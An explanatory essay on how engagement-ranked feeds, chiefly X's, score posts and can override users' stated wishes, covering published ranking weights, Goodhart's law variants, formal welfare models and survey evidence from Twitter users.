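# How engagement-ranked feeds override what users say they want, and how to prevent it

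## How an engagement-ranked feed scores posts, and where users' stated wishes enter

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that a user sees on opening an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X. The simplest kind is a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most large platforms now order their main feed by engagement instead. Engagement is recorded behaviour towards a post, such as watching, liking, replying, sharing or lingering. Engagement-based ranking uses a statistical model to predict which posts the user will engage with most, and puts those at the top.

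Users spent more time on Twitter with the ranked feed than with the reverse-chronological one in randomised experiments cited by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Users also tell platforms directly what they want by following accounts, muting words, pressing "not interested" and answering surveys. These wishes reach the feed by several routes, and on some of them the same user's recorded behaviour can override a wish.

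Outsiders can describe X's ranking in more detail than any other platform's, because X (Twitter until July 2023) has published parts of its code several times since March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined the first release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* and found the same kind of engagement-prediction system that most major platforms run. The outline of X's system therefore applies to other platforms, though the particular numbers do not.

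### From millions of posts to one screen

Twitter said its system had to choose a handful of posts for each user from roughly 500 million a day. Running a large model on every post for every user would take too much computation for any platform, so the system filters posts in stages.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces these stages through the code that X released in 2025. Candidate sourcing gathers about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows ("in-network"). The rest come from other accounts ("out-of-network"), and the system finds them through models of the user's interests and interactions. Ranking scores each candidate. Filtering removes posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that carry a safety flag. Some filters run before ranking and others after it. Mixing then interleaves the remaining posts with advertisements and suggestions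 of accounts to follow.

Twitter's 2023 version ranked posts in two steps, according to the reconstruction in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026). First, a model that needed little compute, the "light ranker", thinned out a pool of about 1,500 candidates. A neural network, the "heavy ranker", then used several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement to estimate how likely the user was to like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, click through to the author's profile, or react negatively to it. Twitter's description, quoted in Hootsuite's *Twitter reveals how its recommendation algorithm works*, gives the network about 48 million parameters and says Twitter trained it continuously on users' interactions to "optimize for positive engagement". Because the training was continuous, each user's behavior changed later predictions.

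In January 2026 X replaced the heavy ranker with Phoenix, a model that its sister company xAI built on the architecture of the Grok language model. According to the documentation in xAI's *X algorithm*, the system still draws candidate posts from followed accounts and from a global pool, predicts engagement probabilities for each post, and combines them into one weighted score.

### The ranking score

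The ranking score is the number by which the system orders posts. In its usual form it is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this post, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts and can be right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of how much each action is worth. Better forecasting cannot determine what the weights should be.

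Twitter was the first major platform to publish such weights. Narayanan explains that the company stores them separately from the code because it changes them often. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* recounts that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found them in a README, the explanatory text that accompanies a code release. (That account equates one reply with 27 retweets, but the published weights make it 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets.) Twitter's engineers soon said that these weights were left over from Jack Dorsey's time as chief executive, and replaced them. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduces the new list, which is in the 2023 column here. The other column shows the weights that X published in August 2026. A dash means that the list has no separate entry for the action.

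| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (retweet) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| Reply with which the author then engages | 75.0 | – |
| Quote | – | 5.0 |
| Share by copying the link | – | 20.0 |
| Share by direct message | – | 5.0 |
| Follow the author | – | 4.0 |
| Click on a profile | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Watch half of a video | 0.005 | – |
| Negative feedback (2023); "not interested" (2026) | −74.0 | −43.2 |
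| Mute the author | – | −58.8 |
| Block the author | – | −31.2 |
| Report the post | −369.0 | −234.0 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the 2026 code, explains that these weights multiply predicted probabilities, and that the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. After the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so they need a large weight to affect the score at all. A one-in-ten chance of a like adds 0.05 to the 2026 score, while a one-in-100,000 chance of a report subtracts about 0.002.

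The formula scores a post using separate predictions for each viewer. As The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) relays from X, one person's dislike does not automatically remove a post from everyone else's feed. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* therefore overstated the risk when it warned brands that a tiny fraction of users pressing "report" could sink a post entirely. Reports can still affect other people's feeds through training, when the model learns to expect objections from similar viewers, but the formula sets no fixed penalty for this.

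X adjusts posts' scores after the addition. In 2023 it multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. The 2025 code multiplies the scores of out-of-network posts by a factor that defaults to 0.75. Narayanan warns against assuming that such multipliers change reach by the same factor, so that doubling a post's score would double its audience, because reach also depends on how users respond to the post and how the system then responds to them.

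### Two posts and one user

This example uses the 2023 weights and invented probabilities to show how the feed scores and ranks two posts for the same user.

| | Post A: probability | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability | Post B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like (0.5) | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| Reply (13.5) | 0.10 | 1.350 | 0.01 | 0.135 |
| Negative feedback (−74) | 0.01 | −0.740 | 0.001 | −0.074 |
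| **Score** | | **0.635** | | **0.161** |

Post A scores much higher than Post B, although the user is ten times as likely to object to it and only a quarter as likely to like it. Post A might be a stranger's provocation and Post B a friend's holiday photo.

The heavy weight on negative feedback removes more than half of what Post A earns from likes and replies. Narayanan counted this weight as one of the good features of the 2023 formula, since it lets users improve their feeds by pressing the button. In this example, though, a ten per cent chance of a reply adds so much to Post A's score that it still ranks above Post B. The weight on negative feedback would have to reach about −127 before Post B overtook Post A.

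In this score, one kind of reaction can substitute for another at a fixed rate, a property Li and Gao call *engagement fungibility*. They prove that any scoring rule with such constant rates ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum. Their analysis concerns positive reactions, where one reply counts as much as 27 likes, but the same arithmetic applies to negative feedback. At the 2023 weights, each percentage point of predicted negative feedback lowers a post's score by 0.74, and five and a half extra percentage points of predicted replies offset that, whether the replies come from delighted or furious readers.

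### What X's later releases show

How much an outsider can check differs greatly among the releases after 2023. The 2025 code runs to roughly 615,000 lines, but Bekavac and Mayer found that it omits weights, thresholds, experiment settings and the prompts for Grok. They count 13 "dead-ends", places where running code depends on something missing from the release. The parts that decide which posts survive filtering and how they rank are among the hardest to inspect. Old code also makes the release harder to check, because 36 references to parameters belong to 2023 components that the current system no longer reaches. The January 2026 release showed that Phoenix predicts "not interested" clicks and mutes, but VentureBeat noted that X again withheld the weights.

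That changed on 13 August 2026, when X added a configuration file with working weights, according to a Russian technology site (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). X still withheld the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying spammers would exploit them (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*). Nobody outside the company can confirm that the published code is the code X runs, a limit that Bekavac and Mayer say applies to code releases in general. The August weights are best treated as X's own description of its system, detailed and probably accurate but not independently verified.

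Li and Gao simulated the feed using posts about the 2024 US election and found that the new weights ranked posts in almost the same order as the 2023 weights, with a rank correlation of 0.995. But their simulated ranker predicts only replies, retweets, likes and quotes. It has no term for objections, so the simulation can't show the effect of the new balance between replies and "not interested".

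With the August 2026 weights, and with "not interested" in place of the broader 2023 category, the invented Post A scores 0.093 and Post B scores 0.107. Post B, the friend's photograph, now ranks first because X has cut the reply weight by almost two thirds and the penalty for an objection by less. X also adds 15 to the reply weight when two accounts follow each other, and if that bonus applied to both posts, Post A would lead again. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in all three cases, so the changes in order come only from the weights the platform puts on replies and objections.

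### What counts as a wish

A person's *revealed preference* is economists' term for what their behaviour suggests they want. Feeds that optimise engagement rely on this idea. Milli and colleagues describe them as treating a user's engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it. A *stated preference* is what the user says they want, in a survey, a setting, a button press or their own words. Milli and colleagues collected stated preferences by asking users, post by post, whether they wanted to see tweets like that one when they used Twitter.

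Neither stated wishes nor behaviour fully shows what is good for someone. People may overstate their appetite for serious news in surveys and understate their appetite for gossip, and defenders of engagement ranking can fairly reply that behaviour is harder to fake. Milli and colleagues set out to test the opposing argument, that much behaviour on a feed is automatic, just as a driver may slow down to look at a car crash without wanting to see more crashes. A ranked feed might also show more emotional posts because users would have picked those posts themselves if they had finer controls than a follow button. Behavioural data alone cannot separate these explanations, so the relevant studies survey users as well as observing them.

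An *explicit signal* is an act meant to tell the system something, such as pressing "not interested". An *implicit signal* is behaviour that the system interprets although the user did not mean it as a message, such as watch time. Platforms count more acts as explicit than this definition does. The documentation in X's *The algorithm*, for example, lists likes and replies as explicit and profile visits and clicks as implicit. But most people who reply to a post are talking to its author, not instructing a ranking model, so a reply is implicit under the narrower definition. A like is harder to classify because some users press it to applaud the author and others in the hope of seeing more posts like it.

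How much Twitter relied on implicit signals in 2023 also depends on how they are defined. Narayanan read the published formula as leaving out passive behaviour, such as pausing on a tweet while scrolling, and approved because people pause at things they would never choose to share. Milli and colleagues, however, include lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes and watching an embedded video among the ten behaviours that Twitter predicted. By August 2026 the weights included one of 0.004 for dwell time. The effect of that weight depends on the size of the predicted quantity it multiplies, and a number of seconds can be much larger than a probability, which is at most 1.

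### Where stated wishes enter

Each control that a user has acts at a particular point in the pipeline, and that point largely decides how firm the wish is.

Following an account adds its posts to the pool of candidates for the feed. X favours these somewhat over posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, but it may still not show them. A followed account can disappear from the feed if the user rarely engages with its posts.

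When a user blocks or mutes an account, or mutes a keyword, X removes the matching posts before Phoenix scores them. Blocking and muting are the firmest wishes a user can express inside the ranked feed, because they apply however many replies the model might have predicted for a post.

Pressing "Not interested" works differently. Each press becomes a training example that helps the model predict similar presses on other posts, and each prediction is added to the post's score with a negative weight. In effect, the platform treats the user's stated wish as one more behaviour to predict, so the press affects later scores only by slightly raising the predicted probability that the user will press the button again.

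The 2023 code also directly penalized the author of the post on which the user pressed the button. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent reading of that code, the system multiplies the author's scores by 0.2 on the day of the press, and the multiplier rises linearly to 1.0 over 140 days. Suppose the user presses the button on an earlier post by Post A's author and the predictions stay the same. Post A's score falls from 0.635 to 0.127, below Post B's. By the tenth day, the multiplier has recovered to just over 0.25, and posts like A rank first again. This contradicts the same account's conclusion that one click removes an author for five months.

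Another input is the topics a user has chosen to follow. Since a May 2026 update, X has supplied these to the ranking system as part of the user's context, along with records such as which posts the user has already been served. A chosen topic can shift the results but doesn't determine them. Users may also be able to leave the ranked feed, as in 2023, when Twitter let people switch to a reverse-chronological one. Switching avoids the score completely, but users lose whatever the ranking did well.

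### Why the measure drifts from the goal

Platforms optimise engagement as a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what matters. They use it because every scroll automatically produces data, whereas few users answer surveys. "Engagement is easy to measure", says Ziv Epstein, first author of a study of X, in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

Goodhart's law holds that a proxy for a goal tends to stop tracking that goal once the proxy becomes the target. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated the original version in 1975, when central banks were trying to steer the economy by targeting the money supply. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," in a 1997 article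 on the auditing of British universities.

In a feed ordered by time, replies may be a fair sign that people found a post worthwhile, because nobody selected the posts to draw replies. Once a platform picks the few dozen posts out of 1,700 that score highest on predicted replies, it also picks posts that draw replies for other reasons, such as provoking people. Later writers have split the law into several formal variants. In its plain form it is a tendency, not a theorem, and the size of the gap between engagement and value on a given platform has to be measured.

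### Three kinds of override

An override occurs when a stated preference loses its effect on the feed. It can happen in three ways.

**Other terms outweigh the wish.** The user's stated wish moves the score in the right direction, but predicted engagement moves it more. This happens with Post A under the 2023 weights, and with the author penalty once it has faded enough for a high reply probability to overcome it. The result follows from the weights and the predictions, so nobody at the platform need have intended it in any particular case. That also makes this kind of override the easiest to study from published code, if the code includes the weights.

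**Later behaviour cancels a "not interested" press.** Suppose a user presses "not interested" on a dieting video, then watches three more over the next week. The model trains on both the press and the watching, and its training generally doesn't make it treat the press as a standing instruction and the watching as a lapse. The data also contain far more watching than pressing, so the predictions drift back to where they were as new behaviour accumulates. Researchers can learn little about this process from static code, so they have to follow accounts over time. Several have used scripted accounts that they control to measure how long the effect of a press lasts.

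**A product decision discards it.** People at the company remove a control, change a default, bury a setting deep in the menus, or stop feeding a signal into the ranking. Editing one number can be enough. Between 2023 and August 2026, X's weight on profile clicks went from 12.0 to 0.0, which removed from the score a behaviour that had once counted almost as much as a reply. The same edit to the "not interested" weight would leave the button in place and apparently working, but the model's prediction of users' objections would no longer affect the score. Companies usually choose between versions of a product with A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons on separate groups of users. When success in those tests is measured by engagement, a change that protects users but reduces engagement starts at a disadvantage. The evidence for such decisions comes mostly from internal documents, court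 filings and the testimony of former staff.

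## Why maximising a good proxy can make users worse off

Once a feed ranks by engagement, how far engagement drifts from value depends on why the two differ. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four causes: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the paper's terms, the platform is the "regulator", meaning whoever steers by a metric, and engagement is the metric.

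### Selecting for luck as well as value

Some posts get many replies only because their authors happened to ask a question at a busy hour, and a feed that ranks by replies selects these posts disproportionately often. This is *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect metric also selects for the noise in it.

Write a post's engagement as E = U + N, where U is its value to the user and N is everything else that moves engagement. Suppose U and N are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, U with variance 1 and N with variance σ². For normal quantities like these, the best estimate of U from E is E multiplied by the covariance of the two and divided by the variance of E. The covariance is 1, because N has nothing to do with U. The variance of E is 1 + σ². So

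average U among posts with engagement e = e / (1 + σ²)

If σ² = 1, a post that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5, and half of its apparent merit is noise.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of metric avoids this effect, but on its own it only makes the top post less valuable than its score suggests. Average value still rises with engagement, so the top post still has the highest expected value. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, calls this the easiest variant to beat and recommends "just use Bayes", which here means discounting each score for the noise in it. On a feed, the discount changes the order only if some posts' scores are noisier than others. Suppose σ² is 3 for celebrity gossip and 0.25 for posts by close friends. A gossip post that scores 4 then has an expected value of 1, while a friend's post that scores 2 has an expected value of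 1.6, so the friend's post should come first.

### When the noise has heavier tails

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses what happens when noise takes extreme values more often than it would under a normal distribution. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak when pushing the metric further stops helping, and strong when it does harm. If value lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential, the average value of the selected posts rises and then levels off. If the noise follows a power law, so that huge values are rare but not negligible, the average value rises at first and then falls, eventually returning to the average across all posts.

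The fall happens because the worthless posts that get into the feed tend to overshoot the cutoff by more than the valuable ones. Suppose the feed shows only posts that score above 10. A worthless post needs noise of at least 10 to get in, and a post of value 1 needs at least 9. If the noise follows a power law, posts that need more of it tend to exceed the cutoff by more. With a decay exponent of 5, the worthless posts that get in score 13.3 on average and those of value 1 score 13, so a higher score among the posts shown is a sign of lower value.

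El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this to set a rough limit on how selective a platform should be. If the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14 per cent can already backfire. Keeping only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. X picks a few dozen posts from about 1,700 candidates, or roughly 2 per cent.

That limit does not carry over directly to every feed. If value has a heavier tail than the noise, the top-scoring posts really are excellent, and the metric gets better as selection tightens. A score like X's is mostly a weighted sum of probabilities, which cannot exceed the sum of its positive weights, so its noise can't have an unlimited tail. Watch time and share counts have no comparably low ceiling. The calculations also assume that noise is independent of value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop that assumption and construct a case in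 which the noise has its heaviest tail where value is lowest, and maximising the metric lowers average value without limit. A feed would come close to this case if the posts that are worst for users were also the ones that occasionally get extremely high engagement.

### Extremal, causal and adversarial failures

In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the feed outside the range where anyone has observed the link between engagement and value. Let r be the share of viewers who reply to a post, and suppose the post's value is 10r − 50r². Most posts have a small r. At r = 0.02, the value is 0.18, close to the 0.20 predicted by the simple rule "value is ten times r". At r = 0.3, the rule predicts 3 but the true value is −1.5, perhaps because posts that nearly a third of viewers reply to are mostly quarrels. In this example, the platform's rule is too simple for the full range. The relationship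 itself can also change. For example, watching might no longer signal interest when a user is still scrolling at two in the morning. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolation and considers it harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

Selecting among existing posts is enough to produce the regressional and extremal effects, but *causal* Goodhart requires the platform to intervene. For example, friendship leads people both to reply to each other's posts and to enjoy them. Adding a button that sends a ready-made reply increases replies without increasing friendship. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in language models that learn from an automatic grader. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the grader may learn to reward length, and selecting on its grades then yields longer answers that are no better. Autoplay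 is an even more direct example because it raises the number of video views without any user choosing to watch.

An intervention can also change users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender that shows a user a number at each of 100 steps and asks whether the next should be higher or lower. The user's answers depend on both a fixed underlying taste and the numbers already shown, so exposure gradually changes what the user says. The metric for choosing a recommender underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the metric and the user's real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the setting that scored highest on the metric, at 61,099, gave a real satisfaction of 986, when another setting would have given 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present this toy example as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it does show that asking users what they want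 does not fully solve the problem, since the feed may already have shaped their answers.

*Adversarial* Goodhart comes from other people pursuing their own goals, such as creators who learn that the feed rewards replies and end every post with a bait question. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish people who exploit a metric for their own purposes from "cobra effects", where the regulator's own reward causes the problem. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A platform that pays creators by the view creates a similar incentive.

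### Usefulness against temptation

So far the unwanted part of engagement has mostly been luck. The damage is more systematic when what raises engagement also harms the user. Suppose each post has usefulness U and temptation T, both at least zero, and the best available posts satisfy U² + T² = 1, so more of one means less of the other. Let engagement be U + 2T and welfare be U − 0.5T.

| Temptation | Usefulness | Engagement | Welfare |
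|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.89 | 0.45 | 2.24 | 0 |

Engagement rises fastest when T grows by two units for every unit of U, so its maximum on the curve is where T = 2U. There, U = 1/√5, or about 0.45, and T = 2/√5, or about 0.89. Engagement is √5, or about 2.24, but welfare is zero because the harm from temptation cancels the benefit of usefulness. The most useful post has a welfare of 1 and less than half the engagement.

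Engagement could have looked like a good proxy before anyone optimised it. If usefulness and temptation vary independently across ordinary posts, and usefulness varies five times as widely, the correlation between engagement and welfare is 0.89. That correlation doesn't show what happens at the far end of the curve, because temptation has hardly varied in the data.

Users lose the most welfare per unit of engagement gained as engagement nears its maximum. A platform that stopped at an engagement of 2.00, about a tenth below the maximum, would keep half of the possible welfare. Welfare is exactly zero at the maximum because of the weights chosen here. If temptation counted once in engagement instead of twice, welfare at the most engaging post would be 0.35, and if it counted four times, −0.24.

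A small misplaced reward can do large damage over a series of choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that must pass through an intermediate state, which has no value in itself, to reach a large reward, M, and then faces a long wait before it can try again. If the agent's objective gives as little as M/20 for being in the intermediate state, and the wait is long enough, the agent maximises its objective by staying there and never collecting M. Attention on a feed is also a means, because users have to look at a post to get anything from it. A score that rewards attention can favour posts that hold people without giving them what they came for.

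### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that leaving something people care about out of a system's score can be enough to cause harm. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world that all draw on a limited resource, and a system optimises only some of them. One example is a feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The designer puts revenue and engagement quality into the objective and leaves out diversity and well-being, which are harder to measure.

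Suppose the feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, and that none of these can fall below zero. Welfare, the sum of the four, is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, the two it measures, welfare rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality have each reached 7.07 and diversity and well-being are at zero. A/B tests run early in this process would show the metric and users' welfare improving together.

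Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Their main theorem makes the stronger claim that, under certain conditions, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes welfare below any given level. The theorem requires that any large enough change to the world be either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns tend to ensure, and that at least one omitted attribute be able to fall very far. In the example above, the omitted attribute could fall only to zero, so users ended up only about two units below where they began. How alarming the theorem is for feeds therefore depends on how far things like sleep or trust in other people can fall. It also depends on whether the omitted attributes compete with engagement for the same attention.

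The same paper also shows that small steps can improve welfare if the system wastes nothing and moves slowly, and its objective covers the attributes that currently yield the most welfare per unit of resource. Someone must also revise the objective in time. By this test, revenue and engagement quality are the right targets in the example only until they pass 5.

### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, trace the gap to how people decide to keep scrolling. They assume that the platform wants to make users happy but sees only their behaviour, so their argument does not depend on the platform being greedy.

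Each user has two selves. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item on screen. System 2 looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user really wants. If an item appeals to System 1, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Only when it doesn't can System 2 decide to leave. Four quantities describe the situation:

- p, which they call *moreishness*, is the chance that an item appeals to System 1.
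- q, the *span*, is the chance after each item that System 2 still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to System 2 while its interest lasts.
- W is what the user would have gained by doing something else for the same time.

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that it wants to go, but System 1 keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding the two phases gives

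session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and stays away if it expects welfare to be negative. With v = 2 and W = 1 the formulas give these results:

| Moreishness p | Span q | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
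| 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A session of ten items can leave the user with a welfare of 10 or 0, and a platform that looks only at session length can't tell which. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement always leaves users with zero welfare. If moreishness rises slightly above that level, users quit altogether, so a platform that kept increasing it would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

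Moreish content is often more enjoyable too, so we can set v = 2 + p. Welfare then grows from 5 to about 6.5 as p rises from 0 to 0.55. Engagement keeps growing until p is about 0.90, where sessions last 14 or 15 items and welfare is again zero.

In the model, if the most engaging feed is not the best one for users, it is either more moreish than the best feed or has a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case can occur even when a user has no impulsive self. Suppose good instructional videos have v = 3 and q = 0.5, which gives two items per session and a welfare of 4. A padded series with v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 keeps the same user for five items but gives a welfare of 2.5.

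Maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if p never exceeds 0.05, every v lies within 0.1 of 2, and sessions on the best possible feed average five items, then maximising engagement lowers users' welfare by at most about 1.1 units. They compare such content to salad and moreish content to potato chips. A host who refills whichever bowl empties fastest does well with salad but badly with chips. A platform could find out which kind it is serving by asking users how they feel after sessions of different lengths. As sessions get longer, the reported benefit must eventually fall if moreishness exceeds span and rise if span exceeds moreishness.

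The model's weakest point is that it counts only System 2's preferences. Items that the user consumes on impulse, past the point where System 2 would stop, are worth nothing. If each were worth half as much as the outside activity, welfare at p = 0.8 would be 3 instead of 1. Someone who values those items as highly as the outside activity would see no loss. Critics of engagement ranking therefore need evidence that people regret this kind of scrolling.

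### A click does not measure how much a user cares

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who have no inner conflict and always choose what they value most. Engagement is still misleading, because a click shows that a user preferred an item to doing something else, but not by how much.

In each round, the platform offers two items, and the user takes the better one or neither. Popular items are moderately good for everyone, while niche items are very good for a small minority and slightly bad for the rest. If the minority is one user in a thousand, a niche item is worth 999 to that user and −1 to everyone else, so its average value is zero.

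If popular items have a value of 1, a user who sees two of them picks one in 84 per cent of rounds. Replacing one with a niche item lowers that rate to 76 per cent for most users and raises it to nearly 100 per cent for the rare fan. The fan's engagement rises by less than 16 percentage points, although the niche item is worth hundreds of times as much to them as a popular one. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are a small enough minority, a platform maximises engagement by never showing anyone a niche item, so it never learns who the fans are.

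An alternative policy begins with one popular and one niche item, then goes back to two popular ones if the user's choices suggest they are not a fan. For a platform that values each round at 99 per cent of the one before, this mixed policy lowers engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises average user value by 53.4 per cent. A platform that values only the current round would lose 10.6 per cent of its engagement. The conflict between engagement and user value is therefore much sharper when a platform gives less weight to future rounds.

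The 53 per cent comes almost entirely from the fans. The model is built so that their benefit grows as their number shrinks, while everyone else loses a little during the trial rounds. In simulations with less extreme distributions, Besbes and colleagues found the same conflict when few users liked niche content, but not in every case. Stated preferences could help here with almost no downside. A user who follows medieval music has already told the platform what it would otherwise have to discover by trial, but a score that counts only predicted clicks gives that statement very little weight.

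### Do returning users show that a feed is good?

A defender of engagement ranking can reply that users would gradually leave a feed that made them worse off. On this view, clicks and time spent may be poor measures of satisfaction, but a platform that aims for return visits over months is aiming for something close to it.

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a return visit shows only that the user expects to be at least as well off on the app as elsewhere. A user who faces p = 0.8 returns every time and gets a welfare of 1, although a feed without the pull would give 5. When engagement is at its maximum, users still return but gain nothing by doing so.

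The objection is stronger for a whole population because people differ in what else they could be doing. For example, v = 2 and q = 0.8 could stay fixed while W ranges evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 across 100 users.

| Moreishness p | Users who come | Items per session | Total items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| 0.8 | 61 | 9 | 550 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 14 | 300 |

As moreishness rises, users with better things to do drop out. Their leaving is a sign of falling welfare that session length doesn't show, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms track the number of active users as well as session length. The defender is right to that extent, since retention is a better proxy than time spent. Total engagement is less reliable. At p = 0.8 it is up by a tenth even though 39 users have left, so a platform that judged an A/B test by total items would approve the change.

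Even this depends on users correctly judging what a visit will do for them. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that they do and that past scrolling doesn't change future tastes, but acknowledge that habit may play a major part in overuse. A user with a strong habit may keep returning to a feed that makes their life worse, in which case retention overstates welfare. People also return when their alternatives are poor, such as when all their friends make plans on one app.

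Retention is also a weak measure of how much users would like content they have never seen. In the model of Besbes and colleagues, a fan of niche content who is shown only popular items still picks one of them in 84 per cent of rounds, exactly as often as everyone else.

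## How far engagement ranking departs from what users say they want

Models can show how engagement might diverge from value, but not how far it has diverged on a real platform. Measuring that requires knowing both which posts a ranking system chose for a person and what that person says they want. Two research teams have collected both by recruiting users of Twitter or X and copying their feeds with a browser extension.

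### Asking users about each tweet

Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each user installed an extension that copied the first ten tweets of their engagement-ranked feed while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. Users could take part up to four times over two and a half weeks, and the final data include 1,730 completed surveys.

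This design separates the algorithm's influence from users' deliberate choices. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in any order, and the comparison with the newest tweets from those accounts controls for that. If they would have picked the angriest of those tweets themselves, they would answer "yes" when surveyed about them.

Milli and colleagues estimated each effect by averaging each user's answers for each feed, taking the difference between the two averages, and averaging these differences over all users. They then divided the result by the standard deviation (SD) of users' averages in the reverse-chronological feed, which measures how much users ordinarily differ from one another.

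| Outcome | Engagement-ranked feed compared with reverse-chronological (SD) |
|---|---|
| User wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
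| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |

Across all tweets, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD). If users' averages follow a normal curve, that difference moves a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. This is a small gain for such a complex ranker over a feed that just shows the newest tweets, though that feed has the advantage that the user picked every account in it.

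The algorithm did worse than chronological order at choosing political tweets. It probably did better on other tweets, since the overall rating still rose. The political tweets it picked were much angrier, which may be why people wanted fewer of them, though the survey included no question about their reasons.

Readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, all four emotions in the survey, with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for whether users come back. The readers also rated the tweet authors' anger and hostility. Since readers may misjudge a stranger's mood, the researchers had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets too, and its labels showed the same overall pattern.

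The sample limits how far these results generalize. About 77 per cent of participants leaned left, and 53 per cent were under 35, compared with 33 per cent of Twitter users in a national election survey. The engagement-ranked feed also included tweets from accounts that participants did not follow, so the results reflect the whole feed as it was in February 2023, not just the scoring formula.

### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

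Milli and colleagues used the survey answers to build a third feed. They pooled each user's tweets from both feeds, sorted them by the user's score and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. The two original feeds shared 2.35 tweets on average, so the pool held about 18 different tweets, and the ten they kept made up more than half of it.

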